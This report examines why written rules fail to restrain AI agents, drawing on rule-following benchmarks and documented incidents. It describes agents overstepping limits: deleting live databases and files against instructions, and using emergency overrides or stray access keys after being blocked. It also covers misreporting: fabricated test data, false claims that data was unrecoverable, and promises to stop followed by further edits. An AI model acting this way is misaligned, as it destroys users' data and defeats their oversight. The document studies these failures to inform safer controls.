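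Simple prohibitions are among the easier instructions for a model to follow. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o always obeyed a ban on commas when that was its only instruction, but it met a requirement for a specific character count only 62% of the time. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) cites an experiment by Mittal in which models had to solve a problem while following rules about the form of the answer. Compliance with the rules in general fell by 2–21%, but compliance with prohibitions hardly fell. This suggests that a rule like "never delete anything" is relatively easy to follow. But unlike a ban on commas, it can conflict with the task, because a model can't easily free up disk space without deleting something.

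### When the rule conflicts with the task

Instructions can come from the company that built the model, the developer of the product, the user, or any documents or web pages in the context window. Companies train models to rank these sources, normally placing the system prompt above the user's messages.

In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this ranking on six then-current models, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude. For example, the system prompt might ask for at least ten sentences while the user asked for fewer than five. Given only one such instruction, the models followed it 74.8–90.8% of the time. When the two conflicted, they followed the system prompt in only 9.6–45.8% of cases on average, depending on the model. Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's instruction raised its rate on the simplest prompts from 47.0% to 63.8%. The models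 seldom mentioned the conflict.

The leading models have since improved a lot. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 99.99% of the time in tests where a user tries to override instructions from the system or the developer. Those tests use hostile messages written by an automated attacker, while Geng and colleagues used ordinary disagreements about length and language, so the two figures measure slightly different things. Smaller open models still do badly. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined eight models and found that some tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and some were unaffected by where the instruction came from.

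A model can also reason correctly about which instruction to follow and then not follow it. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: the model's written reasoning overlooks an instruction, it ranks the instructions wrongly, or it is correct but the answer departs from it. When *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) gave models one task in the system prompt and another from the user, the third kind was the most common for eight of the nine models whose failures it analysed. A user who sees an agent write "I must not delete this" therefore can't be sure that the agent won't go on to delete it.

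*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test to the disk example. It tested agents built on 12 open models on everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, such as paying a grant or clearing out storage. Each task was impossible to finish without breaking a rule, such as a legal hold on some mailboxes. The agent could stop and report the problem, or break the rule and complete the task.

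| Where the rule was | Rule broken, ordinary request | Rule broken, agent told to keep going until done |
|---|---|---|
| In the user's request | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

When agents told to keep going broke a document's rule, the text of the rule had already appeared in their context window 98.3% of the time. In a sample of these breaches, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before breaking it 89% of the time. The agents usually justified the breach by citing the user's goal.

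All of these tasks forced a choice, and the agent had no one to ask, so the rates are weak evidence about routine work. Lee and colleagues also tested no proprietary models. Results varied widely between models: when told to keep going, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%. Still, all 12 models broke rules in documents more often than they broke the same rules in the request. Someone who wants an agent to leave the backups alone is safer saying so in the request than relying on a policy document that the agent will read along the way.

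### When there are too many rules

A user's sentence is added to a long list of existing instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) counted 2,677 words in Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Fable 5, and 17,501 in a leaked file that seems to be a fuller version.

In IFScale, the best-known test of such lists, a model must write a business report that includes up to 500 given words. The best of 20 models included only 68% of the words when given all 500, according to *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, the 2025 paper that introduced the test. Kutomanov's review adds that with 150–200 words on the list, models missed the later ones noticeably more often than the earlier ones.

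A year later, in May 2026, Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, repeated this test and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The test had become too easy for leading models, which now included all 500 words. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip, while DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750.

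The number of rules may still matter. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), published two months later, combined required and forbidden words with rules about length, paragraphs and the exact opening and closing words. An answer counted as a success only if it followed every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
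| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

The two results are compatible. Eliav's models were mostly smaller and his rules more varied, but the difference in scoring matters at least as much. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, independently, would produce a flawless answer only 1.7% of the time. Arize would give it a score of 95%. That may be fine for house style, but if one of the 80 rules is "never delete anything", the user needs to know how often the model breaks that rule, and neither score shows this.

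Moving the rules into the system prompt doesn't reliably help. Eliav found that with 160 rules, two models did better with the rules in the system prompt, two did better with them in the user's message, and Claude Sonnet 5 showed no clear difference.

### When the session is long

A rule can lose its effect during a long conversation even if it stays in the context window. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 50-turn conversations in which the user gave a standing instruction at the start, such as not to use pronouns. Across 11 models, compliance fell by an average of 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user added further instructions, up to three in total, it fell by 63%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% with a single instruction and 40% when the user added more. None of the 11 was among the most capable models of 2026, and another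 model graded the responses, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but compliance declined in every version of the test.

Repeating the rules helps a model follow them. Kutomanov cites a study of conversations about images in which restating all the requirements at the end of the input raised compliance by an average of 22.3 percentage points.

A different problem arises when the conversation no longer fits in the context window. Many agents then compact the conversation, which means that a model summarizes the session so far and the agent continues from the summary. Suppose a user writes in her third message, "Never delete anything, I have no backups." Two hours later, the summary includes that she wants the tests to pass and that the disk is nearly full, but leaves out her instruction. The instruction can no longer affect anything the model writes, and she may get no sign that it is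 gone.

Which instructions survive compaction depends on the product, and few users could guess it from the chat. The software that Lee and colleagues used keeps the user's first message and summarises the rest, so a rule given in a later message can be lost. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026), a guide to the company's coding agent, describes what happens to different kinds of instruction. The agent rereads the main instruction file after each compaction, but it loses an instruction file in a subfolder until it next works there. If the user has called up many "skills", which are files describing procedures, the agent drops the oldest ones first.

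### Filters that screen what goes in and out

Liao's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes Guardrails, a filter sold by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. The user's message first goes to Llama Guard, a model that Meta built to recognise harmful content. Llama Guard returns a verdict for each of several hazard categories, such as non-violent crime. Depending on the customer's settings, Cloudflare's software then ignores the verdict, records it and lets the message through, or blocks the message. The AI's answer goes through the same check before it reaches the user.

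When the filter flags text, ordinary software blocks it, and nothing the main model writes can undo the block. But the filter is another language model, so it can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. Krantz and Jonker explain that a more sensitive setting catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

Whether a filter can help enforce a rule like "Never delete anything" depends on what it checks. A content filter would let "Delete the invoices from 2019" pass because the sentence belongs to no hazard category, so a company would need a filter that reads the agent's commands. Suppose this filter caught 95% of deletions and wrongly stopped 1% of other commands, and one command in 1,000 was a deletion. Out of 10,000 commands, 10 would be deletions, and the filter would catch nine or ten of them. It would also stop about 100 harmless commands. About ten out of eleven stops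 would therefore be false alarms, and a person who had to review every stop would probably start approving the commands without reading them.

Models that check for broken rules also tend to be lenient. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) tested judge models on 500 scenarios, using 57 rules drawn from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The judges found fewer violations of a rule when given the whole rulebook than when given only that rule. Kutomanov cites a test by Harada and colleagues in which answers had to satisfy ten instructions. A judge model passed 65.7% of the answers, but a program that checked each instruction exactly passed only 21.3%.

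Arize ran into the opposite error when Claude Opus 4.7 refused to write some of the business reports, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide" in a vocabulary list. Even after removing the alarming words, the company had to retry many times.

### Permissions and sandboxes

An enforced control works outside the model. When an agent's output contains a delete command, the agent's software passes the command to the operating system, which checks whether the agent has permission to delete that file. If it doesn't, the operating system returns an error, which the model receives as text. The file stays in place however many times the model repeats the command. Compaction doesn't affect the permission, because the permission isn't stored in the context window.

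A sandbox applies such limits to everything the agent runs. OpenAI's Codex uses one by default on a user's computer, relying on the operating system's security features. The sandbox blocks network access and allows changes only inside the current workspace, the folder that holds the project.

If the software has no bugs, this is a real guarantee, but it covers only what the setting restricts. A workspace sandbox protects the family photos in another folder, but the agent can still delete the entire project. To enforce "never delete anything" literally, a user would also have to forbid changes to existing files, since replacing a report with a blank page destroys it too. An agent with those limits can read and advise, but it can't correct a line of code in place or delete its own temporary files.

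The most common failure in practice is that people switch the control off because it makes the tool less useful. Codex users can approve a command that runs outside the sandbox, or give the agent full access to the computer. In the summer of 2026, several people reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files, and one of them lost nearly everything on his Mac. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026), every reported deletion happened in full-access mode rather than behind the sandbox or a request for approval. That pattern is what one would expect if the sandbox works, but it comes from a handful of public complaints, and nobody seems to have counted how many people use each mode.

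An override can also undermine a control that is still switched on. Many of the office tools that Lee and colleagues simulated rejected actions without the proper approval but offered an emergency option, which written procedures reserved for particular circumstances. Agents most often broke the rules by using that option after the normal route was blocked, which accounted for 52 of the 178 breaches the researchers examined. In one case, the tool rejected an agent's attempt to sign for a missing approver, and the agent then released 14 orders through the emergency option. If an agent can use an override by itself, only the written procedure restricts it, and the control works no better than an instruction.

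A feature's name doesn't always show which kind of guardrail it is. Claude Code, for example, has "hooks", which run automatically at fixed moments, such as before each command. Some hooks run a script that can block the command, which makes them enforced controls. Others rely on a model's judgment, which makes them filters. Anthropic calls a written instruction "the wrong tool" for preventing something that must never happen, and recommends hooks and permissions instead.

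All of this concerns ordinary use. People who try to get past a guardrail succeed more often against trained behaviour, instructions and filters than against a well-configured permission.

### What 99.9% compliance adds up to

A model that obeys a rule 99.9% of the time sounds safe. Whether it is depends on how many chances it has to break the rule. If each action complies with probability p, independently of the others, then over n actions

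chance of at least one breach = 1 − pⁿ

For p = 0.999 and n = 1,000, pⁿ is about 0.37, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63%.

| Compliance per action | 100 actions | 1,000 actions | 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.999% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

If a filter catches 95% of the breaches, only one action in 20,000 does harm, and the chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000 drops from 63% to about 5%. This assumes that the filter catches the model's mistakes at least as reliably as it catches other harmful commands, which may be optimistic, since both the model and the filter could fail on an unusual command.

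The formula also assumes that every action carries the same risk. In practice, an agent may spend most of the day reading files, with no risk of deleting one. Suppose that 990 of its 1,000 actions are harmless, and that it follows the rule only 90% of the time in the other ten, where the disk is full or a test keeps failing. Its average compliance is still 99.9%, and the chance of a breach is 65%, almost the same as before. But the failures all occur in the situations where the user needs the rule, which the average doesn't show.

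Breaches may also cluster in particular sessions. Imagine that the agent never breaks the rule in nine sessions out of ten, but in the tenth, a summary omits the rule and the agent breaks it in 1% of its actions. Average compliance is again 99.9%. If each session has 1,000 actions, only about 10% of sessions contain a breach, but those sessions contain about ten each. The expected number of breaches is the same as in the 63% calculation, but the risk is much lower for most users because the breaches all fall on the few whose sessions lost the rule.

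It isn't clear which of these is closer to the truth. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva measured whether models that break one rule in an answer are more likely to break another. In writing tasks the failures were nearly independent, with an average correlation of 0.017. In tasks that involved picking objects out of a picture, the correlation was 0.89, because a model that misperceived the scene got everything wrong. Both figures concern different rules within one answer. An agent's repeated chances to break the same rule in one session could easily be more strongly related, since they share the same context window. The 63% is therefore best read as an illustration of scale, not a forecast for any one user.

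### Better models and imperfect employees

Models are improving quickly, and someone could argue that these numbers will soon be negligible. Arize found a roughly tenfold gain in one year, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

A clean test result, such as Astra's on staying within its authorised target, doesn't guarantee that a model will always follow the rule. If a model breaks a rule in none of 1,000 independent trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 about 5% of the time. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. People also give better agents more to do, which can offset the gain in reliability. In the table above, the chance of at least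 one breach is 63% for 1,000 actions at 99.9% compliance, and still 63% for 10,000 actions at 99.99%. In the study by Lee and colleagues, telling agents to keep going raised the median number of tool calls per task from 22 to 41.

The comparison with human staff is reasonable, because people also forget rules, cut corners and delete the wrong folder. They can hold far fewer instructions at once than a model can. Kutomanov recounts the psychologist George Miller's estimate that short-term memory holds about seven items, which later research by Nelson Cowan reduced to about four. An employee could not work 500 required words into a report from memory, but would keep the list on hand while writing.

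But employers don't rely on the staff handbook alone. A new clerk can't transfer a large sum without a second signature, and most office workers don't have permission to erase the company's database. If agents are about as dependable as people, that is a reason to give them similar limits. One reason to make those limits stricter is that a thousand agents running on one model share the same weights and may all misread a situation in the same way, whereas employees have different weaknesses.

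Written instructions are good enough for many rules. If a user asks for British spelling and the agent uses American spelling once in a thousand sentences, the mistake does little harm. Many rules also have no enforced alternative. "Never delete anything" is unusually easy to enforce because an operating system can recognise a deletion. It can't recognise a tactless email or a misleading summary, so a user who wants to prevent those has to rely on training, instructions and filters, and on reading the result.

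## Cases in which written instructions failed to restrain an AI agent

In July 2025 and April 2026, AI agents deleted the live databases of two software founders who had given the agents written rules. Both founders described the events publicly and the companies involved replied, so we can compare the rules with what the agents were able to do.

### Replit and the code freeze

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was trying out Replit, a website where people build apps by telling an agent what they want. According to a press report reposted as *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. The agent could change both the app and the database, which were inside Replit.

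Lemkin then declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune (2025) calls it a "code and action freeze" and describes it as a protective measure for live systems, which makes it sound like a software setting. According to the reposted report, he only told the agent to freeze the code. That account fits the outcome better, because nothing in Replit's software stopped the deletion. He had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025), and the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs counts eleven separate instructions to leave the live system alone.

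The agent deleted the database anyway, including records of about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. It also produced fake test results and fake data, according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page. Lemkin saw this as an attempt to cover up the deletion and a Replit spokesperson blamed hallucinations, but the fake data would look the same in either case.

The agent also said that the data could not be recovered. According to The Stack, Lemkin seems to have believed it, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that returns an app to an earlier checkpoint and undoes database changes. The agent was wrong, and Replit recovered the data.

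Replit had made the agent and hosted the database, so it had little basis for blaming another company. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, gave Lemkin a refund and said that such a deletion "should never be possible". He promised to separate the agent from live systems. This would be an enforced control, which the freeze had only appeared to be. Lemkin asked how anyone could use Replit for a real business if it "ignores all orders and deletes your database".

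He had already seen the instruction fail several times, though. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* reproduces his post of 18 July, in which he recalls being excited the day before to return to Replit "despite it constantly ignoring code freezes". Yet he kept working while the agent could access the live database. That looks more like overreliance than overtrust, at least regarding the freeze.

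### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. He was using Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and had chosen Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model until mid-April 2026, to run the agent. The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April, though some reports give 25 April, the date of his post about it.

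In that post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane says that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It found a credential that didn't match and tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a cloud storage disk, at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company.

To delete the storage volume, the agent needed an access key, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the key to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single delete command, which Railway's software carried out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database and its backups, and Crane says it was all gone in nine seconds.

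Crane writes that his project had explicit safety rules in addition to those in Cursor's system prompt. He quotes two, both from a message the agent wrote afterwards. One was "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!" The other prohibited "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Git is a program that keeps a project's version history. The agent's command had nothing to do with Git, so the second rule, read literally, didn't apply. Any colleague would have understood that the rule covered the command anyway, and people who write rules in ordinary language count on that understanding. An enforced control that blocked only dangerous Git commands wouldn't have stopped this one either.

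Crane first restored a three-month-old backup and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He had his data back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026, ABC News). A Railway spokesperson blamed much of the earlier delay on a support engineer who thought someone was already handling the case, according to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

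Crane says that every Railway access key has full powers. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that customers could already restrict a key to one workspace, project or environment, and that PocketOS's key had the widest scope available. He concedes that Railway's process for creating keys didn't make the right choice obvious. But none of the restrictions he lists limits what a key can do within its scope. A key for managing the live service's web addresses presumably has to work in the live environment, so even a key restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the live database.

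They also disagree about backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which warns that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Abdelwahab replies that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site for every customer, and that the deletion only made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Both could be right, since a backup that only the hosting company can reach is of little use to a customer who doesn't know about it. In a thread on Railway's help forum, *Postgress volume lost*, an employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent. Crane got his data back after his post spread widely and the chief executive stepped in, but most customers couldn't rely on recovering their data that way.

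Cooper said the cause was a "rogue customer AI" that had a fully authorised key and used an old route into Railway's system. Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, and it has since added the same delay to the old route. Crane blamed Railway most, but he also criticised Cursor, which advertised guardrails against destructive commands. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's report includes no reply from either. Crane told ABC, "I thought we were protected", but said he would still use AI every day.

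### An inbox, a planning mode and a test copy

Summer Yue directs alignment work at Meta Superintelligence Labs, which means trying to make AI systems do what people intend. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how, in February 2026, she asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete, adding, "Don't action until I tell you to." The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but her real one was much larger. The agent apparently lost her instruction when it compacted the session to fit the context window, and it began deleting messages. She tried to stop it from her phone, but that had no effect, so she had to run to the computer it was working on. She later called it a "rookie mistake".

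Users can also be wrong to rely on a product's built-in mode. In Cursor's Plan Mode, the software is supposed to prevent an agent from changing anything until the user approves a plan. Crane describes a case from December 2025 in which a user in Plan Mode typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". The agent acknowledged this and then ran more commands, deleting files and shutting down running programs. A member of the Cursor team admitted to "a critical bug in Plan Mode constraint enforcement". Crane was in a dispute with Cursor when he wrote this, but the admission he quotes is quite specific.

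In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. Cross (2026) reports in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the developer had written "Only modify the copy, don't touch the original". TechRadar based its article, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, on a Reddit post that the poster has since deleted, and nobody has independently verified the story.

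SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are Windows links that look like folders but lead to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders and went through them into the live project. If this is right, the agent may well have been following its instructions as far as it could tell, and a model better at obeying instructions would have made the same mistake. Making the original files read-only would have prevented the deletion.

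### Separating the causes

| | Replit | PocketOS | Yue's inbox | The test copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Deleted data during a freeze | Deleted a volume to fix an unrelated problem | Started deleting, perhaps with the rule no longer in view | Took links for ordinary folders |
| Access | Could change the live database | Found a key with power over the whole account | Could delete email without approval | Could change the original files |
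| Backups | Replit could restore the data | Visible backups went with the volume; Railway had others | Not reported | Version history was lost with the files |
| Weakness in the product | Agent not walled off from live data | Old route deleted at once, with no undo | Stop message from the phone didn't work | Agent mishandled Windows links |
| What the user relied on | A declared freeze | Project rules and advertised guardrails | A rule that had worked on a smaller inbox | A ban on touching the originals |

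Any one of several changes would have prevented Crane's loss in the PocketOS case. The agent could have stopped and asked about the credential. If the key had not been in a file the agent could read, it would have had nothing to send. With a 48-hour delay on the old route, Crane could have undone the deletion himself. Railway blamed a "rogue customer AI" and Crane complained about full-powered keys, each naming a cause that the other could have fixed.

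The model's behavior still matters. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and a careful human developer would have been very unlikely to look for a key in order to wipe a disk. But customers can do less about this cause than about the others. Crane had already chosen a top model and written down the rules.

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, seems to have drawn this conclusion after Claude Code deleted his live database in March 2026. The agent was trying to remove duplicate resources it had created by mistake. Grigorev paid for faster support, and Amazon, his hosting company, restored the data within 24 hours. Chandler reports that none of Grigorev's preventive measures changed the agent itself. He made more backups in more places, began testing every day that they could be restored, and turned on deletion protection. He also wrote that he had "over-relied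 on the AI agent" by letting it run commands he should have reviewed, which removed the last safety layer.

### Asking the agent why

After failures like these, users tend to ask the agent for an explanation. When Crane asked, the agent listed the rules it had broken, ending with four admissions under the words "I violated every principle I was given". He presented this as the strongest part of his case, "the agent on the record, in writing". Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes Lemkin's agent as writing that it had "panicked" and made a "catastrophic error in judgment".

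When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the model writes a new answer from whatever is in the context window. This usually includes a record of the session and the user's question, which often amounts to an accusation. The record may contain reasoning that the agent wrote down at the time, but it doesn't list motives or show why the delete command was more probable than a question to the user. Because the model has learned from human writing, it is likely to produce an apology with a believable motive. People who wipe a database by accident do panic and say so afterwards, so the model would be expected to write "I panicked" whatever had happened inside it.

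The Replit agent's statement about recovery is a useful test of its reliability because other people could check it, and it was false. The agent was just as confident when it told Lemkin that it had panicked, which nobody can check. Since it was wrong about a documented feature of the product it was part of, its account of its own motives deserves no more confidence than its statement about recovery.

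When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction to wait, it answered, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it, you're right to be upset." Her question may have supplied that answer. If compaction had removed the rule, the agent no longer had it until her question put it back into the context window. If the rule had been there all along, the reply would probably have been much the same. What she should do next depends on which happened, because stricter wording might help with a model that had the rule in view and broke it, but would do nothing for one that had lost it.

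Some of what an agent writes after an incident is accurate. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had run a destructive command without being asked and had not read Railway's documentation. A session log could confirm both, but the evidence would then be the log, and the message would at most help a reader find the relevant entries. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. This is plausible because it was working in staging, but a log of commands cannot confirm what it guessed.

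When an AI agent apologizes, it may also name a cause that nobody has established. In November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes. When he came back from lunch, his current syllabus and a year of other notes were gone. He recovered them from earlier versions kept in Dropbox. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the agent wrote, "I deleted your files through my own carelessness". Cross says it remains unclear whether the cause was a misread instruction, a bug in the file-handling tools, or overly broad permissions. If it was a bug, "carelessness" would be a poor description and would lead Baude to look for a more careful agent.

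Agents' statements are an unreliable guide even to what they are doing at that moment. For *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Wu (2026) built 40 small programming projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code followed another. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. It may have been right to do so, since the file is an instruction, but a user who expected the agent to act on its remark would have been wrong.

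A second preprint found a plainer mismatch when its researchers repeatedly asked agents to tidy up code that was already clean. The agents often wrote that they would make no more changes, but Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Flag the Stale Rule, Then Follow It Anyway* (2026), an AI-written digest, reports that up to 71.7% of these replies from Claude Opus 4.8 came with further edits. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, too, agents had usually written a rule down before they broke it. These experiments show that an agent can state a rule correctly, or promise to stop, and still act against what it wrote, but none of them compares a model's explanation with its internal workings.

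Agents also fail to report problems. In November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. An omission may be harder to deal with than a bad explanation. Crane knew that something had gone wrong and could ask questions, but a user whose agent doesn't mention a missing file has no reason to ask.

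An agent's promise never to repeat an action is even weaker than a written rule, because it lasts only until the session ends or compaction removes it. If the product saves the promise to an instruction file, it becomes another written rule, with the same limits as the one the agent just broke. A better way to find out what a rule achieves is to run the same task many times with and without it, on files nobody needs.

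### The cases nobody reports

People are far more likely to post about an agent that wipes a database than about one that follows its instructions. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within a week. Published cases therefore show that an agent can break a written rule with serious results, but users can't judge from them how likely that is.

Larger collections of cases also don't show how often agents fail. Chandler reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, identified 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions. If agents carried out ten million tasks in that time, 698 failures would be about 0.007% of them. If only one failure in a hundred became public, the true rate would be about 0.7%. Both assumptions are invented, and without real figures the count of 698 is of very little use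 for estimating risk.

Tests can measure how often agents exceed their authority, but only on the tasks researchers choose. In an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them in 19.2% of thousands of runs. SmarterArticles used this result to claim that the reader's own assistant oversteps "one time in five", which follows only if the reader's tasks resemble those in the test. Results also differ greatly between models, even successive ones from the same company, as OpenAI found when it tested whether its models stay within their authorised targets.

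Written instructions often work well, though stories about deleted databases may suggest otherwise. In Wu's experiment, the agents at first followed the existing code in only 4.2% of their choices. Adding one sentence that told them to give the code precedence over the project's instruction file raised this to 91.4%. Codex had also rewritten working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and it stopped doing so once the sentence was added.

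More failures may now become public. According to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions during tests, such as sending a false murder tip to the police, and the White House now requires disclosure. A fuller list of failures would help people see what can go wrong, but calculating a failure rate would also require counting the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

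Uneventful sessions can also mislead the user. Yue had watched her agent follow the same routine for weeks before she gave it her real inbox. Those weeks were good evidence of how it would handle small inboxes, where the whole session fitted in the context window, but almost no evidence of how it would handle a large one.

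## How marketing describes AI tools

Jer Crane said he had thought PocketOS was protected. His belief came partly from Cursor's marketing, which had promoted guardrails against destructive commands. Few users read benchmark papers, and much of what they hear about a new AI product comes from launch pages, press briefings and sales pitches. The claims in this marketing fall roughly into four kinds: comparisons with human experts, promises of accuracy, promises of control, and words such as "thinks" that normally describe people.

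### The four kinds of claim

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, promising "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that talking to GPT-3 had felt like talking to a high school student, GPT-4 like a college student, and GPT-5 like "a PhD-level expert" in any topic, according to the BBC's *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*. This claim is hard to disprove because it describes an impression, and because no human expert matches the description, since a doctorate covers one narrow subject.

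By September 2026, marketing compared AI tools with people in general. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released the model, company president Greg Brockman said he believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. OpenAI defines AGI as a system that outperforms humans at economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but left it out of the launch materials, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

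Accuracy claims can be just as loose. OpenAI billed GPT-5 as providing "the best answer, every time" (Fortune (2025)). This was mostly about convenience, since users would no longer have to choose between several models, but someone who saw only the slogan could easily take it as a promise that the answers would be correct. LexisNexis made a more definite claim in October 2023, when it launched the legal research tool Lexis+ AI and described its linked citations as "hallucination-free" (LawNext (2023)).

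Claims of control are about what a product won't do. In September 2026 OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" on a page for business customers, and told users on Astra's launch page that they could delegate tasks "with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". Cloudflare went further in the title of its article about Guardrails, the filter described earlier, by offering to keep AI interactions "secure and risk-free", which no filter that relies on a language model can do.

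The GPT-5 launch page advertised "built-in thinking" and a system that "knows when to respond quickly and when to think longer". "Thinking" refers to a real feature, the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out. But a person who thinks longer about a question usually notices when she doesn't know the answer, and a customer may expect the same of the software.

### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

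The claim "hallucination-free" is specific enough to test. In the spring of 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested Lexis+ AI and two tools from Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). All three tools search a collection of legal documents and place what they find in the model's context window. A Thomson Reuters executive had said that this method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its tool, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts".

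The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before running them, so they couldn't pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam courses. The answers to another 70 depended on the place or date, for instance because a court had since overturned a ruling. Thirty were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a mistaken premise that a good answer would correct.

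Lawyers on the team graded each answer by hand. They called an answer accurate if it was correct and cited sources that supported it, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source for its main points. They called it a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. Another grader, who had seen only the written criteria, relabelled 48 answers and agreed with the original labels 85.4% of the time.

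| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | about 18% |
| Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers | 21% | 44% | about 47% |

The last row, calculated from the others, matters because a lawyer can see when an answer is missing but not when it is wrong. In the third row, Ask Practical Law AI, which draws only on articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, appears about as safe as Lexis+ AI, but nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

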